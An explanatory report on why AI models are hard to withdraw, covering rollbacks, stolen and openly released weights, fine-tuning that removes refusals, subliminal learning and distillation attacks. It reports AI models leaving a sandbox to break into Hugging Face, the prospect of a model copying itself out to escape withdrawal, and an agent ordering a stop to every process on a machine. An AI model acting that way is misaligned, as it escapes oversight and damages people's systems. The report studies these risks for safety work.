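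Letting agents finish avoids this, but some run for hours or days, and the faulty model would stay in use until the longest task ended. Handing the task to the earlier version is quicker, but that version would work from the withdrawn model's notes and plan, and might successfully carry out a bad plan. It might also be unable to finish a task that only the newer model could do.

A pause is often a better first step. OpenAI says that when the monitor on its long-running model pauses a session, the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. In a withdrawal, the developer could similarly pause every session and let people decide which tasks to hand over, undo or abandon. But pausing the model does not stop a program it has already started on another computer.

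### Old versions that are missing or no better

A developer that has deleted the earlier version can withdraw the new one but cannot roll back to the old one. There is little reason to delete the earlier version, since storing 810 gigabytes costs about $20 a month at typical cloud prices. Keeping it usable takes more work, because engineers have to preserve the software that ran it, and the company may have since replaced the chips they wrote that software for.

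The earlier version may also share the fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer also withdraw previous versions if it is unclear whether reverting to one would solve the problem. In their scenario of the model that hijacks requests, the company checks earlier models for the same behaviour before restoring any of them. Even a version that was safe when last in use may have become less safe, because attackers have had longer to study its weaknesses.

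Sometimes a fault lies outside the model. For six weeks in the spring of 2026, users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product around the model caused the problems and that the weights were unaffected, so restoring older weights would not have fixed them. To roll back reliably, a developer has to save each version as a complete package of weights, instructions, filters and software, and be able to restore any part of it.

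If no earlier version is suitable, customers need another fallback. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers and customers in safety-critical fields agree on one beforehand. It could be ordinary software or human operators, and the contract should require the customer to have it ready.

### Theft of the weights

All of this assumes that the developer knows where the copies are. If someone steals the weights, the developer can still withdraw the model from its customers, but the thief can run the stolen copy for as long as they like, without the developer's filters and monitoring. The developer can then no longer fully withdraw the model, and may not know that it has been stolen.

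A thief could copy 810 gigabytes of weights in just under two hours over a connection that carries one gigabit a second. If the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than nine days, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing. OpenAI's framework lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person for access. It also restricts outgoing connections from the environments in which models run.

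A model might copy itself to other computers without a human thief, a possibility that O'Brien and colleagues raised in 2023, when it was still hypothetical. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did one part of this when they left their sandbox. To escape withdrawal altogether, a model would also have to gain access to its own weights, move them out unnoticed and find enough hardware to run them.

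The theft of one company's model can also affect another company's model. In the scenario where attackers might break into approved customers' accounts, people use a leaked copy of one company's model to devise prompts that defeat the filters on a model hosted by a second company. The second company has to withdraw its model even though it has kept its own weights secure.

Withdrawing a model after it has been stolen may make things worse. If its main danger is that it can find security flaws, withdrawal takes it away from people who would repair those flaws, while the thief still has it. The developer might do better to give defenders more access.

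### When a rollback is possible

The claim that API models can be rolled back is easiest to defend if it means only that a developer can stop serving a model on its own computers, which requires neither spare servers nor an earlier version. Returning customers to a safer service requires the developer to have kept a safer version and to have the servers to run it. To end all use of the model, the developer or a cooperating partner must also be able to shut down every outside copy.

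Withdrawing a model takes less spare server capacity early in a staged rollout. At a 1% stage, the old version still handles 99% of traffic, so sending everyone back to it adds only about 1% to the load on its servers. At a 50% stage, sending everyone back doubles that load, and after a full release there may be no servers left with the old version loaded. In the example of a service with 1,000 servers that needs 950 at its busiest, the developer can send everyone back at once during peak hours only while the new version occupies 50 servers or fewer, roughly a 5% stage. Beyond that, it has to switch servers back to the old version first, turn some customers away, or leave some on the faulty model in the meantime.

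## Released weights cannot be recalled

OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025. It could not have done the same with the two gpt-oss models, whose weights it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the two releases and reports that people download the larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, with no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing the copies.

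### Why copies stay in use

Weights are a file that people can copy like any other. A company may store a model on an internal server, a hobbyist may keep it on a hard drive, and others may upload it to mirrors, which are sites that offer the same download. Every copy works as well as the original.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model offline, without anything from the developer. The model sends nothing back, so the developer does not learn who is using it or what has gone wrong. It also doesn't need updates. An old web browser gradually becomes useless as websites change, but a model will still answer questions in ten years if someone maintains software that can run it.

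A developer could release the weights with a program that filters outputs, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable safeguards outside the model.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first model in its Llama series, to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. Within days, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model soon became available through several torrents. People using a torrent download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta could not stop the sharing by getting one server shut down.

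US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta in a June 2023 letter that it should have known LLaMA would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had tracked the copies or sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API or its own restricted environment.

Meta released the model to researchers first, but access stayed limited only as long as all of them kept the file private. If a developer sends weights to 1,000 people and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. A careless tester who uses a model through an API can leak a password, which the developer can cancel, but has no copy of the model to leak.

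### What deletion and licences achieve

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to Android Authority, the team apologised and said it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process. 404 Media reported that several people had downloaded the model before it was deleted and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The missing test does not show that the model was dangerous, but if it had been, deleting the original would not have removed those copies.

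Deleting a released model is still worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* advises that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that offering a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. Many people will look only on the official page, and software that fetches the model by name will fail once the page is gone. The replacement reduces use of existing copies, but only among users who want a safer model, not those who chose the old one because it was easy to misuse.

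The first hours after release matter most. At the average download rate for gpt-oss, weights left up for four hours would be downloaded about 17,000 times. Many of those would be repeat downloads by automated systems, so fewer people would have the file, but one person with a fast connection can put it back online.

Revoking a licence stops only people who care about breaking it. A large company will probably stop using the model and a cloud company will probably stop hosting it, but others may ignore the terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. Some licences also rule out revocation. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, whose copyright grant is irrevocable. A court order could put more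 pressure on hosting companies than a licence does, but it would not affect copies that nobody knows about.

### How well refusals survive further training

Since a developer cannot withdraw released weights, it may try to build safeguards into them. The most common one is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. But anyone with the weights can train the model further (fine-tuning), which can weaken or remove the refusals.

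*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The team modified 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened, in nine ways each. Two of the nine used harmless training data, to imitate a customer who adapts a model for ordinary work. For each model and method, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to an attacker.

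The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to more compliant, specific and convincing answers. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The hardened models did little better than the rest. One lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before tampering it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Harmless training also weakened the refusals, though less. Most of the models had eight billion weights or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

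According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of new defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training, but outside testers have found that the best of them last for several hundred steps. A developer that relied on the inventors' figures when deciding to release a model could not add a better defence to the copies afterwards. It could keep improving the safeguards on a hosted model as attackers learn, whereas those in a released copy change only if the copy's owner changes them.

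### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to uncover it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material. The work was a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). It trained some on the full collection and others on a filtered version. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A gentler filter sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, which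 restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models scored much lower on the team's test of the target subject, which used questions on biology that is related to weapons but safe to publish. Their general abilities showed no decline. The team then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of those later safeguards.

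Filtering harmful material out of a model's training data can be cheap to reverse. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing time. In their own experiments, they removed virus proteins from the training data of protein models, which made the models worse at predicting those proteins' properties. Fine-tuning restored this ability for about $80 even in the largest model, which had three billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect larger models better.

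Attackers may find the data harder to obtain than the computing power. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its dataset for hostile training and the accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble, because few people understand it and most of them are unwilling to help. But this protects only against attackers who lack the data. A government laboratory or a specialist with a private collection would have a much easier time.

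Newer methods raise the cost further. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, only matched an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing on medical text, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by training a model to be bad at medical text while it learned everything else. At one billion weights, undoing this took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing a filter alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* filter, reversing it would cost at most about $2,000 instead of under $100, which would put off casual users but few determined ones.

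Filtering also has two limits that more filtering would not fix. First, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. *Deep Ignorance* found that a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Second, filtering seems to work on knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as writing insults. Most faults that would lead a developer to withdraw a model, such as flattery or deception, are tendencies.

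### Testing for the worst case before release

A developer that cannot respond after release has to consider beforehand what other people could turn the model into. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI considered whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

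In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker modifying an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained two specialised versions, one on biology problems with access to a web browser and the other on 264 hacking puzzles.

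The biology version improved a good deal, partly because it no longer refused. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model below the High threshold, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It performed about as well as o3 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio, and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The hacking version barely improved. All the models scored zero in simulated computer networks unless they received hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, and the company released it.

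This is a far better basis for an irreversible decision than checking how often the original model refuses, but it cannot show the true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not test for self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model to be far from the threshold.

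The test also used the methods available in August 2025, but people can still apply the methods of 2027 to the same weights. A developer can retest a hosted model whenever a new method appears and withdraw it if it fails, but released weights cannot be withdrawn, so the test before release has to account for later methods too. The danger is reduced because attackers may by then prefer a newer and more capable model, but a developer should still leave a wide margin below any threshold it considers dangerous.

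Few developers have tested this thoroughly. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. The AI Security Institute considers careful choice of training data and audits with full access to the weights the two most important techniques for managing these risks.

### Hosting a model first and publishing it later

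A developer can also serve a model through an API for some months before publishing the weights, as Stability AI planned to do with Stable Diffusion. This stage is useful for revealing problems that arise in ordinary use. A tendency to flatter users, like GPT-4o's, would probably appear within weeks, and the developer could fix it before publishing the weights.

A rollout on a hosted service reveals much less about what will happen once people can alter the weights than about how they use the hosted model. On a hosted service, the developer's filters block some requests and its staff can ban abusers. A low rate of misuse may be due to these controls, which the developer loses when it publishes the weights. The users are different too, because some people avoid any service that records what they do.

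Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can look for misuse through a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train the model further while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer preparing for an open release would leave the training data mostly unrestricted to see realistic misuse, and that malicious users would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. But a malicious user who expects the weights to be public in three months has good reason to wait and do the same training then, without leaving a record.

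The fine-tuning stage should therefore be better at finding accidents than deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless training can weaken refusals, and customers who adapt a model to their own documents would run into this without trying. To learn about deliberate attacks, the developer has to carry them out itself, as OpenAI's staff did for gpt-oss, or let outside testers do so on its computers. It can do either without a public stage.

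For risks that depend on altered weights, hosting a model before releasing its weights has little option value unless the developer also offers fine-tuning. The delay might still give defenders time to prepare, for example by repairing security flaws that the model can find.

Developers cannot yet release a model's weights openly and keep the ability to withdraw it, but some researchers have looked for ways to keep that ability while giving users part of a model. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's servers run the rest, so the developer can end all use by switching off its part. Casper and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this approach, including that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers and that constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. Another approach is to publish the weights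 in an encrypted form that works only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the larger gpt-oss model has.

### The case for releasing weights anyway

Supporters of open weights usually accept that a release is irreversible but argue that it is often worth it, partly because it allows outside scrutiny. Even Blumenthal and Hawley, who criticised Meta, wrote that open models let a larger community find and fix vulnerabilities, and allow research that closed systems do not readily permit. For example, Hossain and colleagues could run their tampering experiments because 21 models were available to download and modify. In terms of the five premises, open weights make it more likely that someone notices a fault, but less likely that anyone can end the exposure. This is a good trade for faults that users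 can correct in their own copies, such as a bias in medical advice, but a bad one for faults that attackers want to keep.

Users also benefit from the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. A customer with its own copy keeps it even if the developer closes a service, raises prices, changes its terms or withdraws a model by mistake. A hospital that uses a model through an API could keep an open-weight model on its own computers as a fallback, much as Hugging Face turned to an open model after its break-in. Researchers can also repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model. A reliable way to recall weights would take away all of these benefits, even if the developer never used it.

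The most influential argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that critics should compare an open model with closed models and with older tools such as web search. It found that existing research was insufficient to establish the added risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used a similar standard in its 2024 report on open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, but not restrict the models then available.

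OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss a year later. Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to comparisons with existing models than OpenAI had in previous releases, because a developer can do so little after an open release. They found that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. The comparison was cautious because they had not fine-tuned the competing models and so probably underestimated them. If attackers can already download something about as useful, withholding one more model gives little protection and denies everyone else its benefits.

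But Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that the argument can justify a series of small steps that add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model scores four points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous biology, which is about the margin of the specialised gpt-oss over DeepSeek R1. Each increase looks small, but five releases raise the best score by 20 points. Because nobody can recall the earlier models, that score never comes down, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

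Marginal risk is also a poor defence for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. With that lag, an open-weight model would match the restricted hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra between March and September 2027. Its developer could not argue that an equally capable model was already available to download, though the developer of the next such model could.

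A developer has less reason to hold back a model if it expects a competitor to publish soon. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. They propose common standards under which developers would release a model openly only after showing that its risks are manageable, and would offer more limited access to the rest. Without such standards, a careful developer that keeps its weights private can still withdraw its own model, but the public may get the same abilities from a model that nobody can withdraw.

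## Models built from a withdrawn model

By the time a developer withdraws a model, other people may have built new ones from it. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the new model stays on the developer's computers. Someone who downloads open weights and fine-tunes them, or merges them with another model's weights, holds the new model themselves. In distillation, a company trains its own model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and doesn't need the teacher's weights.

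*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open models, counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights. This excludes student models, which are trained on the outputs of another model, the teacher. A student can pick up a fault from its teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights, so a developer that withdraws a model has to consider its students too.

### Fine-tunes on the developer's service

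A common way to fine-tune a model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, to add to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the calculation for each table of weights *W*₀:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*k*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are two narrow tables of new numbers, *k* is their width (the rank), and *α* scales their effect. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 8, the adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in *W*₀.

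An adapter is useless without the original weights, so deleting those weights disables every adapter trained on them. But if the developer only points its alias to an earlier version, the fine-tunes may keep running on the faulty weights, because customers request each one by its own name. Some services may instead store a complete set of weights for each fine-tune. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not give details of its procedure. However the fine-tunes are stored, the developer can find every hosted one and switch it off. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* makes the general point that providers of closed models have more direct ways to monitor and moderate use.

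Rolling a fine-tune back is harder than switching it off. The adapter's numbers fit one particular *W*₀, and adding them to an earlier version's weights could have unpredictable results. So someone has to fine-tune the earlier version on the customer's examples and test the result. Until then, the customer has only the plain earlier version, which may not do the job they trained the fine-tune for.

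### Fine-tunes of downloaded weights

When a developer withdraws open weights, models that other people have built from them keep working, as do copies of the original. Adapters are a partial exception, because an adapter contains only the added weights and a new user also has to find a copy of the original model.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced families of derived models among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 descended from two of those eighteen. Some families on the site were nearly 40 generations deep. Of the 191,072 recorded links between a fine-tune and its parent, 40,922 (about 21%) had a parent that was itself a fine-tune. A developer that warned only the people who had fine-tuned its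 model directly would therefore miss many later versions.

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) gives a much larger figure, about 3.02 million links, from a July 2025 snapshot of about 1.86 million models. This figure includes merges, adapters and versions with rounded weights as well as fine-tunes. It does not show how many models are derived, because there are more links than models, partly because a merged model has several parents.

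Neither study can measure how often people record the parent, because both rely on recorded links. The fine-tuning links would cover about 10% of the models on the site. The rest include models trained from scratch, other kinds of derived model, and fine-tunes whose makers never named a parent. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, the page that documents a model. Models with known relatives almost always had one. Derived models' cards were on average about half as long as their parents', and around 30% contained wording that suggests software wrote them.

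A few missing records can make it impossible to trace many of the models built from a withdrawn model. If people name the parent model 80% of the time, the chance of tracing a fifth-generation model back to the original is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Licence terms also get lost. Laufer and colleagues found that parent and child models had different licences in about 15% of cases, and that the child's licence tended to be less restrictive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, but Gemma's descendants often carry licences with no such condition. A developer's licence could require users to install safety corrections, but people using models several generations removed from the original might never see that requirement.

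Some people would ignore a warning anyway. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They add that open models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for a harm.

### Whether the fault is inherited

A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so it inherits any faults in them. Further training doesn't always remove them. A model that gets drug doses wrong will probably still do so after training on legal contracts, but one that flatters people may stop if a customer trains it on blunt answers. Merging averages the model with another, which can weaken a fault that the other model doesn't share, but can also introduce the other model's faults.

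Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs of models do. But they compared descriptions of the models, such as licence, language and task, so the result is not evidence about faults. Someone has to test a particular fine-tune to find out whether it has the fault.

A student model can inherit a fault through the answers it learns from. If the teacher's answers are flattering, the student will learn to flatter too. The student's developer could try to remove the flattering answers before training, but recent experiments suggest this may not be enough if the student and teacher are closely related.

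### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through data with no visible connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version of the study published in *Nature*. The team instructed GPT-4.1 to prefer a certain animal or tree, such as owls, had it produce data consisting only of numbers, and trained a student on that data. When asked for its favourite, the student named the teacher's more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

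The team then used a misaligned teacher, one that gave malicious answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from its outputs, but the student still produced harmful answers more often. This result matters more for withdrawal than the transfer of a preference for owls, because a developer that withdrew the teacher might think its filtered outputs were safe to reuse.

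The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud's explanation, in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, is that training a student to resemble its teacher in one respect tends to make it more similar in others. If both started from the same weights, a change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also makes the rest of the student more like the teacher. In a student built from a different model, the same change need not be related to owls.

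Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait. A later experiment makes Hickok's explanation less likely, at least for small models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers, preserving only how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. In Pythia models with 160 million weights, this kept 40–92% of the effect. No single number revealed the preference, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have found nothing to remove.

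Other teams have reproduced the effect but disagree about how robust it is. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B chose "cat" in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a control. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the adapter's rank and on the instructions the student saw. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model. They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, though Tang and colleagues reproduced it that way in a small model.

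The evidence on unrelated models is mixed too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between unrelated models, but it was much weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When one was a Pythia and the other an OLMo, 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points among those students.

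Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer with a different method, in which the student writes text and learns from the probability the teacher gives each possible next word. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. An outsider using an API usually gets only text, so this result matters most for developers that distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A developer that withdraws a model should therefore test its smaller versions for the fault too, even if they have different architectures. But the experiments mostly cover simple preferences in small models, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves distillation between different models, and closed frontier models, to future work.

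### Distillation without permission

An outside company that distils a hosted model will usually start from its own base model, so subliminal learning is probably a minor concern. The student can still learn the teacher's visible faults and dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could easily reach. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in how people see their progress, but it says it linked the accounts to each company through technical evidence such as network addresses.

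*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that six Chinese companies have collected billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It reports that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2, a model whose weights Moonshot has published. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o, but it has no control over Kimi-K2. The advisory does not say whether the data came from the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

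Keeping a model behind an API therefore doesn't guarantee that the developer can withdraw every model built from it. API access is still very different from releasing the weights. A student reproduces only some of the teacher's abilities, and training a strong one takes a company with a lot of computing power, which is easier to identify than a hobbyist who has downloaded the weights. If that company keeps the student on its own servers, it can also withdraw the student.

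But Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which may make them more dangerous than the original in that respect. This is plausible because a distilled model is trained on the original's answers, which don't include the filters and monitoring around a hosted model, and whoever trains it has little reason to collect refusals.

A fast withdrawal helps only if it comes before the distiller has collected enough data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer that took four days to withdraw a faulty model could leave a company that switched this quickly about three days to collect the model's outputs. A small first stage would also help. If the new version went to a random 1% of accounts, a network of 20,000 accounts would have access through only about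 200 of them, and a stage limited to approved testers might keep the network out altogether.

Developers can also make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. For a campaign the size of MiniMax's, a 99% cut would leave 130,000 exchanges and a 90% cut would leave 1.3 million, more than eight times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Distillers can also avoid the developer's service by buying conversations from third parties, a route that *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as hard to stop. New defences also cannot remove data that a company has already saved.

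### An example with all three kinds

Suppose a company serves a model through an API and has also published its weights. The company discovers that the model treats pounds as kilograms when calculating a child's medicine dose, and so recommends about 2.2 times too much. Customers have made 300 hosted fine-tunes. Hugging Face lists 500 more made from the downloaded weights, and a rival has trained one student model on conversations with the company's model, which it bought from a reseller.

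| | Who can be told | Who can stop it | What the company cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tunes | All 300 customers | The company, within minutes | Nothing on its own service |
| Downloaded fine-tunes | The makers of the 500 listed models, through the site | Each person who holds a copy; Hugging Face can remove the public pages | Private versions, and public ones that do not name their parent |
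| Distilled student | The rival, if the company knows about it | The rival, if it has kept the weights to itself | The student, if nothing links it to the purchased conversations |

The company should switch off all 300 hosted fine-tunes first, then test each one with a standard set of dosing questions. At 200 questions per fine-tune, the tests would take 60,000 requests, a small job for a large service. The company could soon restore a fine-tune that only sorts invoices, but one that answers parents' questions would have to wait for a corrected model.

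For the downloaded versions, the company can post a warning on the model's page, write to the makers of the listed fine-tunes, and ask Hugging Face to remove versions that fail the test. A clinic that downloaded the weights two years ago and runs a private fine-tune will learn of the fault only if someone there reads about it in the news. The clinic may not know which model its supplier started from.

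The rival's student model will probably have the fault if the purchased conversations included wrong doses. It probably won't if they were all about programming, especially as it has a different base model. The company can't check unless it knows the student model exists and has access to it.

The company could help the people it cannot find by publishing the dosing questions along with its warning. Anyone could then test their own model without knowing which model it was built from. This works for a dosing error because the questions are harmless. If the fault were a way to get instructions for a weapon, publishing the test would show attackers how to exploit every copy still in use.

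## Outputs and harms that remain after a withdrawal

When the company in the dosing example switches off its model, parents stop getting wrong doses from it, but the doses it has already given stay wherever people put them, which may include a clinic's leaflet or a pharmacy's website. Someone has to find each one and have the authority to change it, and that person often doesn't work for the developer.

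### Where outputs stay

Cached answers are usually the easiest outputs to remove. Many services save the answer to a common question and show it to the next person who asks, which is cheaper than running the model again. A rollback doesn't necessarily clear these caches, so a shop's help page could keep showing answers from the withdrawn model. The developer and the shop can each empty their own caches within minutes, but visitors' browsers may hold copies too. Most cached copies expire on their own, though a faulty answer with a 24-hour expiry time can remain for up to a day after the withdrawal.

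Published text is much harder to find, because nothing in an ordinary paragraph identifies the model that wrote it. A developer that has kept the model's outputs could search the web for matching passages, but would miss any that people had reworded. Only a site's owner can correct a page, and archives and other sites may have copied it by then. Other companies may also have used the text to train their own models.

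A company can usually find the code that a model wrote for it, since programmers keep a dated history of their changes and some coding tools add the model's name to each one. Reversing those changes may take much longer. Suppose a model wrote a password check in March, and its developer withdraws the model in September because the code it writes has security flaws. By then 40 other files may depend on the check, so programmers have to write a replacement and test everything that uses it instead of restoring the February version. If the company has sold the software to others, each buyer also has to install the update, and attackers can use the flaw in a buyer's copy until then.

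Agents on long tasks often keep notes in files for later sessions. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how such notes can pass from one company's model to another's. Prime Intellect, which trains AI models, had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work for two weeks on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model in the fewest steps. During the first run, each agent wrote down its best ideas for the other. Codex's best result was 3,296 steps before this exchange and 3,205 after it, though it had also had more time. Later runs started from both agents' earlier work. If Anthropic had withdrawn its model between runs, Codex would still have had Claude's notes.

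Models can pass on mistakes in the same way. Prime Intellect suspects that the agents gave up on some promising methods too early. One of the methods it cites from the first run is SOAP, a training method that was later part of the settings with which Claude set a record. If a model records that a good method failed, its successor may never try it. The customer can find such notes on its own computers, where the developer can't see them, and delete them or restore an older copy. But Prime Intellect has published all of its agents' notes, so deleting its own files would not remove the published copies.

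An agent's completed actions also leave records at other companies. A customer can find an unwanted purchase on a bank statement, but the seller decides whether to take the goods back, and an airline may not refund a cheap ticket. If the agent deleted files, the customer needs a backup from before the deletion. A company that keeps each backup for 30 days can't recover the files if it learns of the fault 31 days after the deletion.

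Some actions destroy things that nobody has backed up. OpenAI describes a minor incident from tests of its long-running model, in which the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on a machine. The command timed out. If it had worked, staff could have restarted the programs, but any unsaved results would have been lost.

### The NanoGPT case

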